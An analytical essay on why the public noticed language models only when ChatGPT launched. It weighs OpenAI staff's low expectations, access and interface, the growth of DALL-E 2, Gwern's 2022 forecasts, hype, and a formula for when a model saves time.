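Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that the first testers were lukewarm because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI put the project aside and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions. That effort failed, partly because OpenAI lacked suitable training data, and the company returned to ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

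Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that more than 100 million people visited ChatGPT's site within two months of its launch. Analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that GPT-3 took about two years to reach one million users. Kahn notes that Facebook took ten months to do so, but this comparison favours ChatGPT, because Facebook began in 2004 as a site for students at a few universities.

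Greg Brockman later called the public's enthusiasm for the model behind ChatGPT his "prediction error". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and the older model looked so poor by comparison that staff could not imagine anyone wanting it. He said OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to prepare its computer systems for GPT-4, which staff expected to cause the real excitement.

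This account, from 2026, makes the launch sound more deliberate than Brockman did two months after it, when he admitted to Kahn that he had not known whether it would work. But in both accounts he expected little. That is consistent with how unprepared OpenAI's systems were for the number of users, with even the login page becoming a bottleneck.

Knowing what a system could do was not enough to predict when people would notice it. OpenAI's staff had access to the best models and understood them better than almost anyone. They correctly expected GPT-4 to be much more capable, but they misjudged how the public would respond to a weaker model that staff used every day.

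### Better training or an easier product

OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT for conversation, so the product's success does not prove that access and the interface were the whole problem. However, Altman has said that the model was in the API for about ten months and that he kept urging developers to build a chat product with it, but nobody quite did. His account supports the view that the model was already capable and only the product was missing.

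Two facts weaken that view. OpenAI's rules had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which gave developers a good reason not to build one. And text-davinci-003, the API model most similar to ChatGPT, came out only two days before ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. OpenAI had trained its predecessor on written demonstrations and highly rated samples, but without the trial-and-error training that text-davinci-003 received, so a chatbot built in the spring of 2022 would probably have been somewhat worse than ChatGPT.

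Better training was not enough either, since InstructGPT followed instructions for ten months without attracting the general public. Adding a chat window was also not enough, because OpenAI's paid testers had both and didn't know what to do with them.

After ChatGPT launched, users could learn from one another. Within 24 hours people had asked it to debug code, write a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, script an episode of *Seinfeld* and do their homework. John Schulman, one of its developers, remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots. As an invented example, suppose one user in a thousand finds a use that others want to copy. There is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that none of 200 testers finds one, but among a million users, about a thousand would. A product can therefore seem pointless in a small test and catch on when everyone can try it.

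Free public access also did not guarantee that a model would be well received. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific work, because it produced inaccurate information. William Fedus of OpenAI recalled this episode when he explained why he had not expected ChatGPT to attract so much attention. Galactica was online too briefly, however, to be much of a test of public access.

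The most plausible explanation is that the new training made ChatGPT worth returning to, while the free chat window led people to try it and made the results easy to share. To measure the two effects separately, OpenAI would have had to give similar groups of people the same model, some as a chatbot and others through the playground.

### DALL-E mini and DALL-E 2

Access also mattered for image generators. DALL-E mini became a craze in June 2022 and reached more people than the much better DALL-E 2 because they could use it. OpenAI was still admitting at most 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2, which probably had no more than about 10,000 users by the end of the month.

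Open access let the DALL-E mini craze spread but did not start it, since the tool had already been free for nearly a year. The smeared faces in its images may have helped, because a bad picture of a celebrity is funny enough to share. No reliable count of DALL-E mini's users is available for comparison.

DALL-E 2's growth is a cleaner test, since the model stayed essentially the same while access changed. OpenAI admitted more than a million people after it began a paid beta in July, according to a timeline it published in 2022. By 3 November, five weeks after the waiting list ended, more than 3 million people were making over 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Restricted access had clearly been holding back use of DALL-E 2, whereas ending GPT-3's waiting list a year earlier had increased its use comparatively little. A newcomer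 to DALL-E 2 needed only to describe a picture and could judge the result at a glance, but getting a good answer from the original GPT-3 took more skill.

### The gap Gwern saw in 2022

Gwern argued in 2020 that ever larger models would become much more capable. Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern suspected in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that much of the remaining scepticism came from an unusually wide gap between the best AI and the AI that people met in daily life. There had been no such gap in 2000, because all the systems "sucked at everything". By 2022 Google's PaLM was vastly better than the chatbot in Amazon's Alexa, but people still assumed that bad translations and automatic video captions from cheap, outdated programs were typical of what the laboratories had.

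In the detection experiments, one reader assumed that AI writes bad grammar, which was reasonable for someone who knew only the programs on a phone. Such people misjudged the best systems because those systems were so much better than the ones they had used. This gap was largely a result of restricted access, since Google did not let the public use PaLM.

Gwern blamed the gap partly on COVID-19, which had distracted people who might otherwise have followed AI. Gwern had decided early in 2020 to stop reading about the virus and concentrate on AI, and thought most people had done the opposite. A shortage of graphics chips also contributed, because many researchers and hobbyists could not get new ones and were still using chips from five years before. Businesses were still learning to manage remote work and spreadsheets.

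Gwern then predicted that, over the next two years, the large technology companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their best models directly. They would instead run them in the background to rank search results or answer questions, and the striking products would come from start-ups.

Events matched the forecast for six months. Kahn reports that Google had hesitated to release LaMDA, the chatbot that one of its engineers had thought sentient, because misuse could damage Google's reputation. A company of about 300 people released ChatGPT, and Google then reportedly declared a "code red" and planned to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate a search engine with a chat interface within the year.

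In a later note, Gwern called this "the most important wrong prediction" of the essay, but did not regret it much. Gwern wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a slightly improved InstructGPT with a more convenient website would be. Gwern thought this was partly because ordinary people do not know in advance what will convince them, and that it might just as easily have taken GPT-4 to do so.

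This excuses Gwern for not foreseeing ChatGPT, but it is a weaker excuse for making the forecast so confidently. The big companies could be cautious without falling behind only as long as their competitors were cautious too, and Gwern expected start-ups to be bold. One popular product was enough to put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Gwern had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he thought an arms race was unlikely.

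Like OpenAI's staff, Gwern predicted what the models would do more accurately than how companies and the public would behave. In the essay, Gwern named video as the next thing AI would learn to generate, expected someone to get round to music, and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a turning point. All three have since happened, though the largest mathematical results came only in 2026.

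### Hype, crowded news and the usual pace

Some people heard about language models early but dismissed them. By the time ChatGPT launched, years of exaggeration had worn out the phrase "AI", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup*. One forum user later recalled that GPT-2's unicorn story and OpenAI's safety warnings about the model had persuaded them that the technology would not amount to much. They changed their mind only when ChatGPT let them see typical answers, not just ones the developer had picked.

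Distrust cannot explain most of the public's lateness, however, because people can't dismiss something they have never heard of. It better explains why researchers and readers of technology news were late, since they had already seen the arguments about GPT-2 and the Guardian's GPT-3 essay.

The evidence that other news crowded out AI is weaker still. The decline in AI coverage after 2018 that Ryazanov and colleagues mention began well before the pandemic, and both the rise they measured after ChatGPT's launch and the DALL-E mini craze came during the war in Ukraine. The pandemic may well have distracted individual researchers, as Gwern thought, but the war did not stop the public from noticing products that people could try and talk about.

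Kahn offers a more ordinary explanation by comparing ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape appeared in 1994. Portable music players also existed before the iPod, and smartphones before the iPhone. The public was not especially late by this standard, because ChatGPT came only two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper.

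The comparison is fair, but it is compatible with the explanation based on access and interfaces. In each of Kahn's examples, the technology spread slowly until a company made it easy to use. If slow spread alone were the cause, public attention should have risen gradually through 2021 and 2022, without a jump when ChatGPT launched.

After the first rush, ChatGPT did spread at a more familiar pace. If a million people had used it by day five and 100 million by day 60, the total doubled about every eight days. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*. That looks like no growth since January, but Similarweb had counted everyone who visited the site, and OpenAI counted only people who used ChatGPT within a single week. Two years later it had 800 million weekly users, which is one doubling every eight months. (Willison describes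 them as monthly users.)

Many people heard of ChatGPT soon after its launch, but use spread over several years. About half of US adults had heard of it within two months, yet in 2026 only 49% had used any chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, more than two and a half years after launch.

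### The case for ignoring the early systems

People who paid no attention to text generators before 2022 can say that they missed very little. A busy person doesn't need to know about a tool until it saves more time than it costs. Suppose a task takes d minutes to do by hand. With a language model, writing the prompt takes t minutes and checking the answer takes c. If the model is right with probability p, and a wrong answer means doing the task by hand after all, the average time is t + c + (1 − p)d. The model saves time only if

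p > (t + c) / d.

If someone can write an email in ten minutes, but spends four minutes experimenting with the prompt and four checking the result, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time to save them time on average. The original GPT-3, which had described a mix of cranberry and grape juice as fatal, was not that dependable for most people's work.

Programmers were an exception, and their case supports this argument. They could often check a suggestion quickly by running it, so c was small, and they adopted Copilot in 2021, when most other people had no similar use for a language model. Kahn adds that OpenAI was surprised by how many people wanted to use GPT-3 to write code.

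Customers' spending also suggests that the early models were not yet very useful. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022, while spending more than $500 million. Businesses had been able to buy access to GPT-3 for two years and had good reason to use it if it cut their costs. OpenAI's employees could use the models for anything they liked, but Brockman recalled that none of them had thought of ChatGPT, "This is really useful."

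People also have limited attention, and looking closely into every technology that journalists called revolutionary would have wasted a great deal of time. Other technologies had disappointed people who took an early interest in them. Plagiarism Today pointed out that eight years after Tesla introduced Autopilot, most drivers had never been in a fully self-driving car.

Defenders of this view could also cite events after ChatGPT's launch. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many were plausible but wrong. The technology site CNET had to correct many of its machine-written articles. Altman called such systems "impressive but not robust", saying that someone who sees a demonstration a hundred times begins to notice the weaknesses.

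These last examples also count against the argument. ChatGPT was unreliable too, and millions of people still found it useful, so unreliability alone had not made the earlier systems useless. Some people were already benefiting from them: in March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Revenue in 2022 may also have been low because of the same ignorance that kept Willison's followers from trying the playground. If so, it isn't independent evidence that the models had little value.

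InstructGPT both raised p and lowered t because it could follow plain requests. If the prompt for that ten-minute email takes one minute instead of four, a model that is right just over half the time is already worth using. By this formula, most people had good reason to ignore the models until InstructGPT's release in January 2022, and less reason afterwards. Someone who waited for ChatGPT missed at most ten months of using a less convenient tool, which is a small loss unless their work involved a lot of routine writing.

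### Being late about what would come next

People could be right that GPT-3 was no use to them and still be badly unprepared for its successors. This mattered little for most people but more for schools, which set essays as homework on the assumption that students had to write them themselves. By late January 2023, school districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT on their networks, and some Australian universities planned to return to supervised exams on paper. The speed of these measures suggests that few institutions had a plan, although OpenAI had predicted AI writing assistants in 2019 and GPT-3 had written essays for the Guardian in 2020.

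Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued that releasing products early reduces the shock to society by giving people a sense of what is coming. A Plagiarism Today writer had expected that kind of gradual introduction, starting with better grammar checkers and editing tools, but felt ChatGPT arrived as if every car had gained a self-driving mode overnight. From OpenAI's side, the introduction had been gradual, starting with the staged release of GPT-2. But few people outside the field had followed the earlier releases, so most of the public had no warning.

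Better access and a simpler interface could correct people's view of current systems, but they did much less to correct expectations about future ones. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 had the skills to use any public model but still misjudged what Copilot could already do. The 2023 panel answered almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, and its forecast for mathematics was still off by about two decades.

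Plagiarism Today's writer had noticed machine-written text unusually early. The writer recalled that in September 2017 The Washington Post had disclosed using a program called Heliograf for about 850 articles in a year. The writer was therefore not surprised when AI writing tools arrived later, yet months after ChatGPT's launch still thought generative AI might turn out to be a fad like NFTs.
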